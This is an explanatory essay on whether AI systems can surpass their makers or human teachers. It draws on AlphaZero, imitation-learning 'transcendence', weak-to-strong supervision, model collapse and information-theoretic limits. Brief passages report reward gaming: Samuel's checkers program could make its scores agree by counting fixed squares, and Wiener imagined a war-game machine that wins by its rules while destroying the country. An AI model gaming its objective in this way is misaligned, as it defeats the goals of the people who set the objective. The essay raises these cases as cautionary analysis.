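Go is the clearest case of a machine with knowledge its makers lacked. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had written successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn them. In chess, AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people already knew. Silver and colleagues found that it learned to play the twelve most common human openings, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game.

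### Lessons for grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether AlphaZero had new ideas to teach people. It would have few if it won only by calculating more. They looked for patterns in its network that explained why it preferred one line of play to another, and kept those that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve and that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

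Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the other side's king. This made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later, although players are usually taught that a queen is worth more. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move.

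The study was small and had no comparison group that studied other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, or that some of the later puzzles were easier. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose another, so their scores may understate how often they found it. The results are only modest evidence that AlphaZero had chess ideas that strong players lacked and could learn. If the results hold up, AlphaZero's advantage does not come from speed alone.

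### What selection needs

Selection needs a reliable test of success, enough trials, and a set of candidates that includes better ones. Board games meet these conditions unusually well.

A program will get better at whatever its test rewards. Samuel noted that if he reversed the sign of the term for having more pieces, the program would learn to lose its pieces more and more skillfully. He also saw that if the program checked its scores only against its own later scores, it could make them agree perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes. He prevented this by always including the number of pieces in the score.

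The danger is greater outside games. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules in a way that destroys the country. It could not learn from real wars, because people would probably wipe themselves out before it had enough experience.

Ashby hoped to use selection to find an organization of society that kept unemployment and violent crime low and every family's income above a minimum. These criteria are fairly clear, but one trial of an economic policy can take years, and nobody can repeat it under the same conditions. Ashby suggested running the trials in a faster model. That solves the problem of time, but the machine will find whatever works in the model, including any policy that works only because the model is wrong.

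Even unlimited trials cannot find a rule that is not among the candidates. Samuel's program could change the weights of the 38 features on his list and combine some of them, but it could not invent new ones. He wrote that he had tried and failed to define some concepts that checkers experts seemed to use, so he could not program them. In this respect, the maker's knowledge did limit the machine. A learner that makes small changes can also get stuck with rules that are better than all similar ones but worse than some very different ones. Ashby thought this kind of search was especially hard in chess, where moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position. AlphaZero's makers avoided the limit of Samuel's list by using a network that could form its own features, so they did not have to know which ones mattered.

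## Can a model trained on human examples surpass them?

Unlike AlphaZero, which started without any human games, a language model starts with human writing. This gives the maker argument a modern form, which holds that a model trained only to imitate people can at best match them, and will copy their mistakes along with their skill.

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. The model gives every possible token a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to match what people tend to write. To produce text, a program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. When a setting called temperature is 1, the program uses the probabilities as they are. When it is near 0, the program almost always picks the most likely token.

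### Why exact imitation cannot beat the best expert

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) were the first to formalize the argument, in *Transcendence*. In their setting, several experts answer the same questions, and each answer earns a reward based on its quality. The model learns from the experts' combined answers, with each expert contributing an equal share for every question. The model transcends the experts if its average reward on a set of test questions is higher than the best expert's.

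A model that imitates the mixture exactly gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities for it, so its reward is the average of their rewards. If three experts get 50%, 60% and 70% of the questions right, the model gets 60% right. An average is never higher than the largest number in it, so the model cannot beat the best expert, no matter how large it is or how much data it has.

The proof that a model cannot surpass the human experts it learned from assumes that the model samples its answers at a temperature of 1 and that every expert contributes equally to every question. Neither assumption has to hold in practice.

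### How a low temperature turns imitation into a vote

Suppose a chess expert has ten legal moves to choose from, and one of them is best. The expert plays at random 40% of the time and otherwise finds the best move. One random move in ten is also the best one, so the expert gets it right 60% + 4% = 64% of the time, and plays each of the other nine moves 4% of the time. A model that imitates the expert exactly is also right 64% of the time. But the best move is the most common one in the data, so a model that always picks the most common move is right every time.

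Temperatures in between give intermediate results. The usual method raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities before rescaling, which raises the best move's share from 64% to about 97%.

Picking the most common answer among several experts amounts to a vote. The winner can be an answer that no single expert gives most often. Suppose one expert plays the best move 45% of the time and a blunder 55% of the time, while another plays the best move 45% of the time and a different blunder 55% of the time. In their combined games, the best move gets 45% of the vote and each blunder gets 27.5%. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, though the winner only needs more votes than any other answer.

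### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess models with 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They started with about one billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023, and gave each model only the games of players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the written record of a game without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

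At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. A player rated 1500 can expect to take over 90% of the points against one rated 1000, so this was a large improvement for the first model. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that voting mainly removes occasional blunders.

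A vote removes mistakes only if the voters make different ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found that they varied most in the set of games by players rated up to 1000 and least in the set that went up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that random errors alone do not explain the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The 1500 player lacks knowledge, and a vote among people who lack the same knowledge will not supply it.

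A simpler possible explanation is that a small model playing without seeing the board cannot get much beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. They also compared the model with individual players rather than a group. A thousand players rated 1000 might also have reached 1500 if they had voted on every move, so the model surpassed each of its makers but may not have surpassed them as a group.

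### Specialists, and answers that no expert knew

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of errors "skill denoising" and adds two more ways a model can surpass a group of experts. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the relevant specialist would. In skill generalization, it combines what several specialists know to answer a question that none of them could.

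They tested all three with simulated experts. They took a network of facts about real people, places and things, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could already know the answers. Each expert had some true beliefs and, in most of the experiments, some false ones, and wrote paragraphs based on them. They then trained a language model on these paragraphs and had it complete sentences about the facts.

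In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 experts, the model got over 80% of the facts right at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. The correct answer usually wins with only a fifth of the votes because the wrong votes are scattered over many answers.

Skill selection works even at a temperature of 1, because it doesn't assume that every expert contributes equally to every question. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer every question in their own field correctly and every question in the other's field wrongly. Each scores 50% on a test that covers both fields equally. If the lawyer writes 90% of the texts on law, and the doctor 90% of those on medicine, a model that imitates the texts exactly scores 90%. Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts, a model can outperform both in this way only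 if each expert writes more, on balance, about the questions they answer better than the other does. In their simulation, a model could learn nearly all the facts from experts who each knew only 1% of them, if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

Generalization was much harder. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but neither could say where the company's founder was born. A model with a billion parameters, trained on 80,000 examples of such two-step facts that single experts did know, got 34% of the new combinations right. Guessing from which names tend to occur together would have scored 20%. The model's score rose to 37% when the training text worded the separate facts in more varied ways, and to over 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate step before answering.

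Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the step turns generalization back into selection, since each half of the answer is known to at least one expert. The answers were still new to every expert. Turing observed that people do not see everything that follows from what they know. This is even more true of a group, because its members have not read everything the others wrote.

### Predicting people and being one

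The model described so far only recombines what its experts believed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* that predicting people can take more ability than the people have. For example, a reporter can record yesterday's temperature by reading a thermometer, but a model that has to predict the number before seeing it would do better if it could forecast the weather.

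One example is Tycho Brahe, the 16th-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets for years. Johannes Kepler later used these records to show that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never discovered. A model trained to predict each position of Mars before Brahe writes it in his journal would make better predictions if it could work out how Mars moves. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the model help with this, even though Brahe could not have done the same.

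The argument is sound, but it depends on Brahe's measurements, an external signal that reaches the model through his journal. Brahe also believed, wrongly, that the sun circles the earth, and a good predictor of his writing would have to predict that too. A model could therefore become better than Brahe at astronomy and still give his wrong answer when asked to continue his text. Similarly, a model that perfectly predicts a weak chess player has to play that player's blunders, even if it could recognize them.

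In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the Brahe example. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used software to find a formula that described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance. The software found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include distance.

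*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the way Vafa and colleagues set up the training. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighboring places. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their model fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had, when it was given a long stretch of the orbit, but formed an internal representation of Newton's forces when it was given only the last few positions.

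This is a good answer to the claim that such models cannot find physical laws, but a weaker answer to the claim that machines cannot exceed their makers. Newton's law needs only a planet's present position and velocity, and Liu and colleagues knew this when they limited how much past data the model could use. That restriction was very general and did not contain the law, but it came from people who already knew the law. They also used simpler orbits, with one planet and a fixed sun.

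The Brahe example therefore holds for predicting where a planet will be, the ability that training directly rewards. Even for that ability, the evidence comes from millions of exact simulated orbits, not from one astronomer's journal. Whether the model also finds the law behind the orbits depends on how people build it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite the orbit studies, and claim only that imitating people is enough to surpass them "in principle".

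### Learning from a weaker teacher

A more direct test is to give a model a single teacher that is clearly worse than it could be. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI to study how people might one day supervise machines more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those answers, mistakes included. They measured the result as a share of the possible improvement:

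performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the same student scores 80% when trained on correct answers, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on a set of language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. Students usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer.

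A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would be no more accurate than the teacher, so any gain must come from imperfect copying. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) reports that the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals its misfit, a measure of how much it disagrees with the teacher after training. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

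The student can be right when it disagrees with its teacher because it has already learned a great deal from human text, and the teacher's answers mostly show it which task to do. These experiments are therefore strong evidence that a student can surpass its teacher, but weaker evidence that it can surpass everyone it has learned from. Burns and colleagues similarly warn that their students had already been trained on plenty of human-level work, which may have made the task artificially easy.

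Some of a teacher's errors harm a student more than others. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove for a simple class of learners that a student picks up the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other.

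Newer methods try to remove the teacher's mistakes before the student sees them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to judge from a teacher's internal activity whether its answer was right, and kept only the answers it rated highest. They tried this on chess puzzles with a teacher of 0.6 billion parameters that solved only 6.9% of them. A student with 14 billion parameters got these results:

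| What the student learned from | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| A random sample of the teacher's answers | 38.1% |
| The teacher's most trusted answers | 44.1% |
| Trusted answers, with each student teaching the next larger one | 48.2% |
| The same number of puzzles with correct answers | 40.0% |

The weak teacher's answers worked better than correct ones mainly because of the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles the filter had selected but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student solved 43.6%, almost as many as before. The filter had selected puzzles that were good to learn from, many of them easy. It had been trained on puzzles with known solutions, so the process still relied on correct answers indirectly.

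In 2026 AI agents took over some of this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues worked on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, using a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the cost of the agents' work as about $18,000.

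The agents could have their predictions scored against the correct answers as often as they liked, so their search had a strong external signal even though the student's training did not. Their methods also did not always work in other settings. The best one worked on mathematics and programming too, but another failed on programming, and a third method gave no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on one of Anthropic's full-size models.

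### Errors that all the experts share

Voting fails when most of the experts make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of them hold one false belief and the other 40% know the truth. A model that imitates them exactly is right 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0 it is never right, because the false belief wins every vote. Skill selection can correct the false belief if the people who know the truth write most of the text on the subject, but not if nobody knows the truth.

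A model cannot find an error that all its sources share by comparing them. If every thermometer in a house reads two degrees too high, their readings will match. Li and Cai prove a version of this for a student model with several weak teacher models. They describe two situations in which each teacher's answers are exactly the same, but the student should rely more on the first teacher in one and more on the second in the other. No amount of further unlabeled data would show which situation the student is in.

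Imitation also gives a model no direct way to tell whether a new idea is right. Abreu and colleagues note that their three modes leave out "skill discovery", in which a model learns a skill that none of its sources had, even in part. AlphaZero did this through self-play, where the rules of the game determined the winner. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are not evidence about what imitation alone can do, because the models could get feedback from a proof checker on whether an argument worked.

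Correcting shared errors similarly requires information from a source other than the experts who made them, such as an experiment, a game result or a modest number of answers known to be correct. In Li and Cai's setting, the number of correct answers needed to choose among several teachers depends on the number of teachers and how their errors align, not on the student's size.

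## What information theory does and does not forbid

A general theorem in information theory implies that comparing sources cannot reveal an error they all share. This theorem and a related rule about computer programs are both true, but neither limits a machine's skill, because neither accounts for how much work a calculation needs. People nevertheless cite both as proof that a machine cannot produce more than somebody put into it.

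### Two theorems about processing

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much we learn about one thing by observing another. Suppose somebody draws a card from a deck of 32. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it, so the uncertainty is 5 bits. Learning the suit leaves eight possible cards, or 3 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the suit and the card is 2 bits.

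The data processing inequality concerns an unknown *X*, some data *Y*, and a result *Z* that somebody calculates from *Y* alone:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I* is the mutual information. A person who knows only the card's suit still has eight cards to choose from, however long they calculate. Random numbers don't help either, unless they carry information about the card.

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object. The complexity *K*(*x*) of a string of symbols *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program can do much better than list them. If a program *f* turns *x* into *f*(*x*), then

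*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that depends on the programming language. The reason is simple: the shortest program for *x*, followed by *f*, already prints *f*(*x*).

This rule looks like the maker argument in mathematical form. Eric Holloway, who also argued for "peak AI", turned it into a fable in Mind Matters' *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?* An inventor offers a king a machine that will produce new inventions forever. The king's adviser supposes that the shortest recipe for the machine has 100 lines. After 1,000 inventions, each with an element the others lack, the shortest recipe for the collection must have at least 1,000 lines. But the machine's 100-line recipe produces the collection, which is a contradiction. Holloway concludes that computers "can never originate, they only regurgitate".

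A new invention does not always need a new line. A program of a few lines can print prime numbers forever, each different from all those before it. Holloway could define "new" as "impossible to derive from what came before", but then no theorem that follows from known axioms would be new. The machine in the fable also uses random numbers, which add complexity that the adviser leaves out. Complexity is a poor measure of an invention's worth, since random noise has more of it than anything else of the same length.

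### Perfect chess from a short program

Chess shows that great skill can require little information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the rules fit into a few hundred bytes. A short program can combine them with an exhaustive search that follows every possible game to its end, then works backward, assuming that each side always picks its best option. This program defines perfect play, so perfect play has low complexity. A record of a thousand games between beginners almost certainly has higher complexity, because no short rule predicts their blunders.

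Nobody can run the program to completion. With 30 legal moves in each position, a chess game of 40 moves a side can be played in about 10¹¹⁸ ways. A computer that followed a billion billion of them per second would need about 10¹⁰⁰ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Recognizing repeated positions would save a great deal of work, but not nearly enough to make the search feasible. Yet a program of about the same length that runs the same search on tic-tac-toe finishes in a moment.

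The rule about complexity therefore allows someone who knows only the rules of chess to build a perfect player. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a formula for a similar gap. A list of 1,024 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 in an unknown place, contains the 10 bits needed to locate the 1. By the paper's formula, someone with time to read only half the list gains 5.5 bits on average. Reading the rest yields the other 4.5, although the list has not changed.

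### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information for a learner with limited computing time. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the program *P* that minimizes this sum:

length of *P* + average of log₂(1 / *P*(*X*))

The first term is the number of bits needed to write the program. The second is the number of further bits needed to specify the data *X*, given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second is called time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this much time can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that learner. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either.

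They tested the idea on cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbors. Finzi and colleagues applied a rule 48 times to a row of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They compared three rules, each of which takes just eight bits to write down:

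| Rule | What happened in training | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The models quickly learned to predict the result | low | low |
| 30 | The models made no progress | high | low |
| 54 | The models kept improving slowly | medium | high |

A very short program can therefore produce data from which a limited learner can discover a lot. Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same way. Although its network has tens of millions of parameters, a short program can describe both the game and the training method, so training added almost no information by Kolmogorov's measure. But working out the value of a bishop in a given position from the rules takes an enormous amount of computation, and the network stores the results of much of it.

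They also use epiplexity to explain why synthetic (computer-generated) data can help a model even though the data processing inequality seems to make such data worthless. They advise generating it by a process that is hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so each multiplication yields a difficult problem with a known answer. Being hard to reverse is not enough, however, because rule 30 is also thought to be hard to reverse and gave the models nothing to learn.

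A model can even learn methods that played no part in producing its data. In one experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The program only looked up entries in the table. The model received the table with some entries missing and learned to estimate them from the sequence. Similarly, a crime writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to name the murderer before the last chapter has to reason from the clues. This is another reason a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the writers' abilities.

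The theory is incomplete. Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero by analogy and do not measure its epiplexity. They think the length of the program that generated a model's data probably sets no fixed limit on the model's epiplexity, but they have not proved it. High epiplexity also doesn't mean that what a model learns will be useful for a given task. More computing power can even lower epiplexity. With enough of it, the models that worked through rule 54 step by step performed better, probably because they had learned the simple rule and no longer needed the complicated patterns.

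### Missing facts and missing consequences

Zenil and colleagues distinguish two ways to learn something. Computation can reveal consequences of what a learner already has, while observation supplies new evidence. For example, anyone who knows what a prime is can find the millionth prime number by computation alone, but learning the weight of an unweighed stone requires a measurement.

The data processing inequality rules out obtaining missing facts from unrelated data, but it doesn't restrict working out the consequences of facts already known. In information theory, a mathematical truth is certain from the start, because a reasoner with unlimited time would have no doubt about it. The mutual information between that truth and any data is therefore zero both before and after processing, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. So the mathematical proofs of 2026 did not violate it. Holloway infers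 that AI can improve only by taking in more data, which is true when it lacks facts but not when it needs to work out the consequences of facts it already has.

Many discoveries need both, like Kepler's, which took Brahe's measurements as well as a great deal of calculation.

### Model collapse

Training models on the output of earlier models is risky because calculation cannot restore lost facts. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in performance as developers train each new generation on increasing amounts of AI-generated data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that rare events in the original data vanish and the model's behavior narrows.

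Sampling alone can reduce diversity when each model learns from the previous one's output. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences and its successor learns only from those. A word that belongs in 1% of sentences has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. If it is missing and the successor copies the frequencies exactly, neither the successor nor any later generation will use the word. Zenil and colleagues define diversity as the chance that two random draws differ, and calculate that each generation keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/*N* of it, where *N* is the number of samples. With 100 samples per generation, 37% is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

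This calculation assumes that each generation's data replace the previous generation's. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome can be very different if developers add the new data to the old, though avoiding collapse still depends on certain conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable under pure replacement for data that follow a bell curve, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the result. *Context Collapse*, however, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both findings can be true because a model can stop improving without collapsing.

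In a simplified model without sampling errors, Zenil and colleagues show that the error can disappear even if the share of real data shrinks toward zero. If the share is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Whether the error disappears depends on the total correction over time.

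### Can a closed loop improve itself?

A model can avoid collapse without getting better. Zenil and colleagues point out that if a model's only goal is to match its predecessor's output, the best possible result is an exact copy. To improve on its predecessor, the model needs some other standard of what counts as better.

The paper's subtitle makes a stronger claim, that self-improvement and the AI "singularity" are not near without "symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues use this term for building and testing explicit programs, equations or rules. They accept that a neural network could do this, and write that developers are already adding such methods to systems including Fable and Astra. They are therefore arguing for a limit on one way of training, not forecasting a ceiling for AI in general.

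Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, published a broader result in September. They consider a model that generates its own training data and then learns from them, round after round. If *X* is the ability it is trying to acquire, then

*I*(next model; *X*) ≤ *I*(current model; *X*)

The proof applies the data processing inequality twice, once to generating the data and once to training on them. It assumes that neither step uses any information about *X* beyond what the current model contains. Outside data or a check against correct answers would break this assumption.

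Test scores can rise without violating the bound, which applies to information. Wang and colleagues had a four-billion-parameter model write its own questions and train on them, treating its most common answer to each as correct. A second, much smaller model helped weight the examples and determine when to stop. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, probably because the model already contained much of the information it needed and training made that information easier to use.

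The gains did not last when training went on for too long. In a simpler loop, Wang and colleagues tested the model on 500 problems as training progressed, with eight attempts at each:

| Round | Correct on a single try | Correct at least once in eight tries | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
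| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

Performance with five other methods also rose, leveled off and declined. The theorem cannot explain the decline in the table, because according to an appendix this loop compared its answers with the correct ones and so was not closed in the theorem's sense. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated training on solutions the model could already produce, an explanation that fits the falling number of different solutions.

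How far a closed loop gets also depends on how well the model can check its own work. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested this with puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. A model with four billion parameters taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight people without seeing correct answers. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with correct answers.

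### Games, experiments and proof checkers

AlphaZero seems to refute all of this, since it trained on games it generated itself and became far better than any person. Zenil and colleagues reply that its loop was never closed, because the program could not change the rules or decide who had won. A proof checker provides the same kind of external signal, since it rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is. The share of human-made data in such a loop can fall to zero without removing that signal.

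Of these signals, an experiment can supply a missing fact, while a proof checker or the rules of a game supply only consequences that a model could in principle calculate from the axioms or rules. A learner with limited time cannot calculate them all, so it still learns from the result of a game, and Ashby was right to count that result as information. A loop with a proof checker can therefore go far beyond its makers' knowledge of mathematics, but it cannot find out whether a new drug works.

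*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is strongest where the check on the results is most reliable. It ranks formal checkers highest and a model's evaluation of its own work lowest. About three-quarters of the papers appeared in 2026 and one person sorted them, so the finding is a broad pattern rather than a precise measurement.

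Even a perfect check does not guarantee unlimited progress. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs in a small language for transforming text, with an exact checker for every answer. The success rate rose with each round of training, but the original model overtook the trained one when both had many tries. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at finding solutions that the original could already find on rare occasions. AlphaZero's progress from random play shows that not every training loop with a good check has this limit.

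The hardest case for self-improvement is open-ended science, where nobody can fix the test in advance. A system studying an unfamiliar process must decide what to measure and which experiments would distinguish rival explanations. Zenil and colleagues ask what would stop such a system from adjusting its tests until they agreed with its theories. Human scientists face the same danger, which they limit by repeating each other's experiments. A machine could do this too, but it would need access to the world, not just its own output.

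### "Conservation of information"

"Conservation of information" is a theorem about searches, not a law of physics. *The Conservation of Information* states that finding a successful search takes at least as much information as completing the original search. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, uses the theorem to argue for intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer.

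Suppose a prize is behind one of 1,024 equally likely doors, so finding it takes 10 bits of information. Suppose also that there are guides, each of whom always points to one particular door, and that every door has the same number of guides. Picking a guide at random is no better than picking a door at random, so finding a guide who points to the prize also takes 10 bits.

The example assumes a blind choice among guides spread evenly over the doors, but real searches rarely start this way. Similar designs often perform similarly, so making a small change and keeping it if it helps works much better than chance on many problems. Dembski can reply that this regularity is itself information, which must have come from somewhere. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he announces a monograph whose title includes the claim that searches "only redistribute existing information". Even if that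 is true, the information can come from the environment, and the theorem does not show that it came from a mind or from whoever wrote the program.

The monograph nevertheless opens with a version of the maker argument, claiming that the information evolutionary algorithms produce "always needed first to be programmed into them". A forum post, *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, disputes this with the story of a critic who insisted that one such algorithm was only repeating what its programmer had put in, then failed to find the solution it had found. This is only an anecdote, but Samuel's checkers program, which beat its programmer, supports the same point.

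### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all methods of learning or searching perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, if every problem is equally likely (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). For example, suppose four lamps are each on or off, with all 16 patterns equally likely. Someone who sees that the first three are on still has a 50% chance of guessing the fourth, whatever method they use.

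The no-free-lunch theorems assume that the world has no patterns to learn. Wolpert, who proved the first of them, writes that they in no sense advocate this assumption. Under it, a scientist who always chose the theory that had predicted new data worst would do as well as one who always chose the theory that had predicted it best. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that all search methods tie over a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values in any problem always gives another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, temperatures along a road change gradually, but shuffled ones would jump about at random.

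*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. Wolpert cautions that patterns in the world do not by themselves justify any particular method, because the method also has to suit those patterns.

These theorems do not rule out a machine that is better than people across a wide range of tasks. They also apply to people. Averaged over all possible problems, a human expert does no better than someone who guesses at random, so the theorems give no basis for ranking people above machines.

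## Proofs about what a maker can know of its creation

Mathematical logic offers the maker argument more support than information theory does. In 1951, the logician Kurt Gödel said that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Samuel Alexander, 2019) quotes this remark and proves that, under ideal conditions, a machine that fully understands the machine it builds ranks above its creation on a certain measure of mathematical knowledge. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a shorter version of the proof.

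### Counting past infinity

The measure uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the finite numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, up to ω × 2 and far beyond. Counting down through the ordinals always ends, even though counting up can go on forever. Someone counting down from ω must name a finite number next, such as a million, and then has at most a million steps left.

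Alexander lets computer programs stand for ordinals. Each program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than those of all the programs it prints:

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | the program for 0 | 1 |
| Print the program for 1 | the program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that adds another "Print" each time round | the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
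| Print the loop | the program for ω | ω + 1 |

A program that prints only notations for ordinals is itself a notation, for an ordinal larger than any of theirs. A program that prints itself cannot be a notation, because its ordinal would have to be larger than itself. So no program can print every notation and nothing else, because it would then be a notation and have to print itself.

A machine's score is the smallest ordinal larger than the ordinals of all the programs it knows to be notations. If it recognized only the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, it would score ω. Alexander argues that a higher score requires intelligence, because it involves spotting the pattern in the existing notations and inventing one that goes beyond it, like the loop in the table. This link is a conjecture, but the theorem does not depend on it.

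### The proof

The theorem is about ideal machines that assert only truths and know everything that follows from what they know. Suppose machine X builds machine Y, knows Y's code, and knows that Y asserts only truths.

1. Imagine that somebody tells Y to list notations forever. Since X knows Y's code, X can write a program, P, that prints Y's whole list.
2. X knows that Y asserts only truths, so X knows that everything on the list really is a notation.
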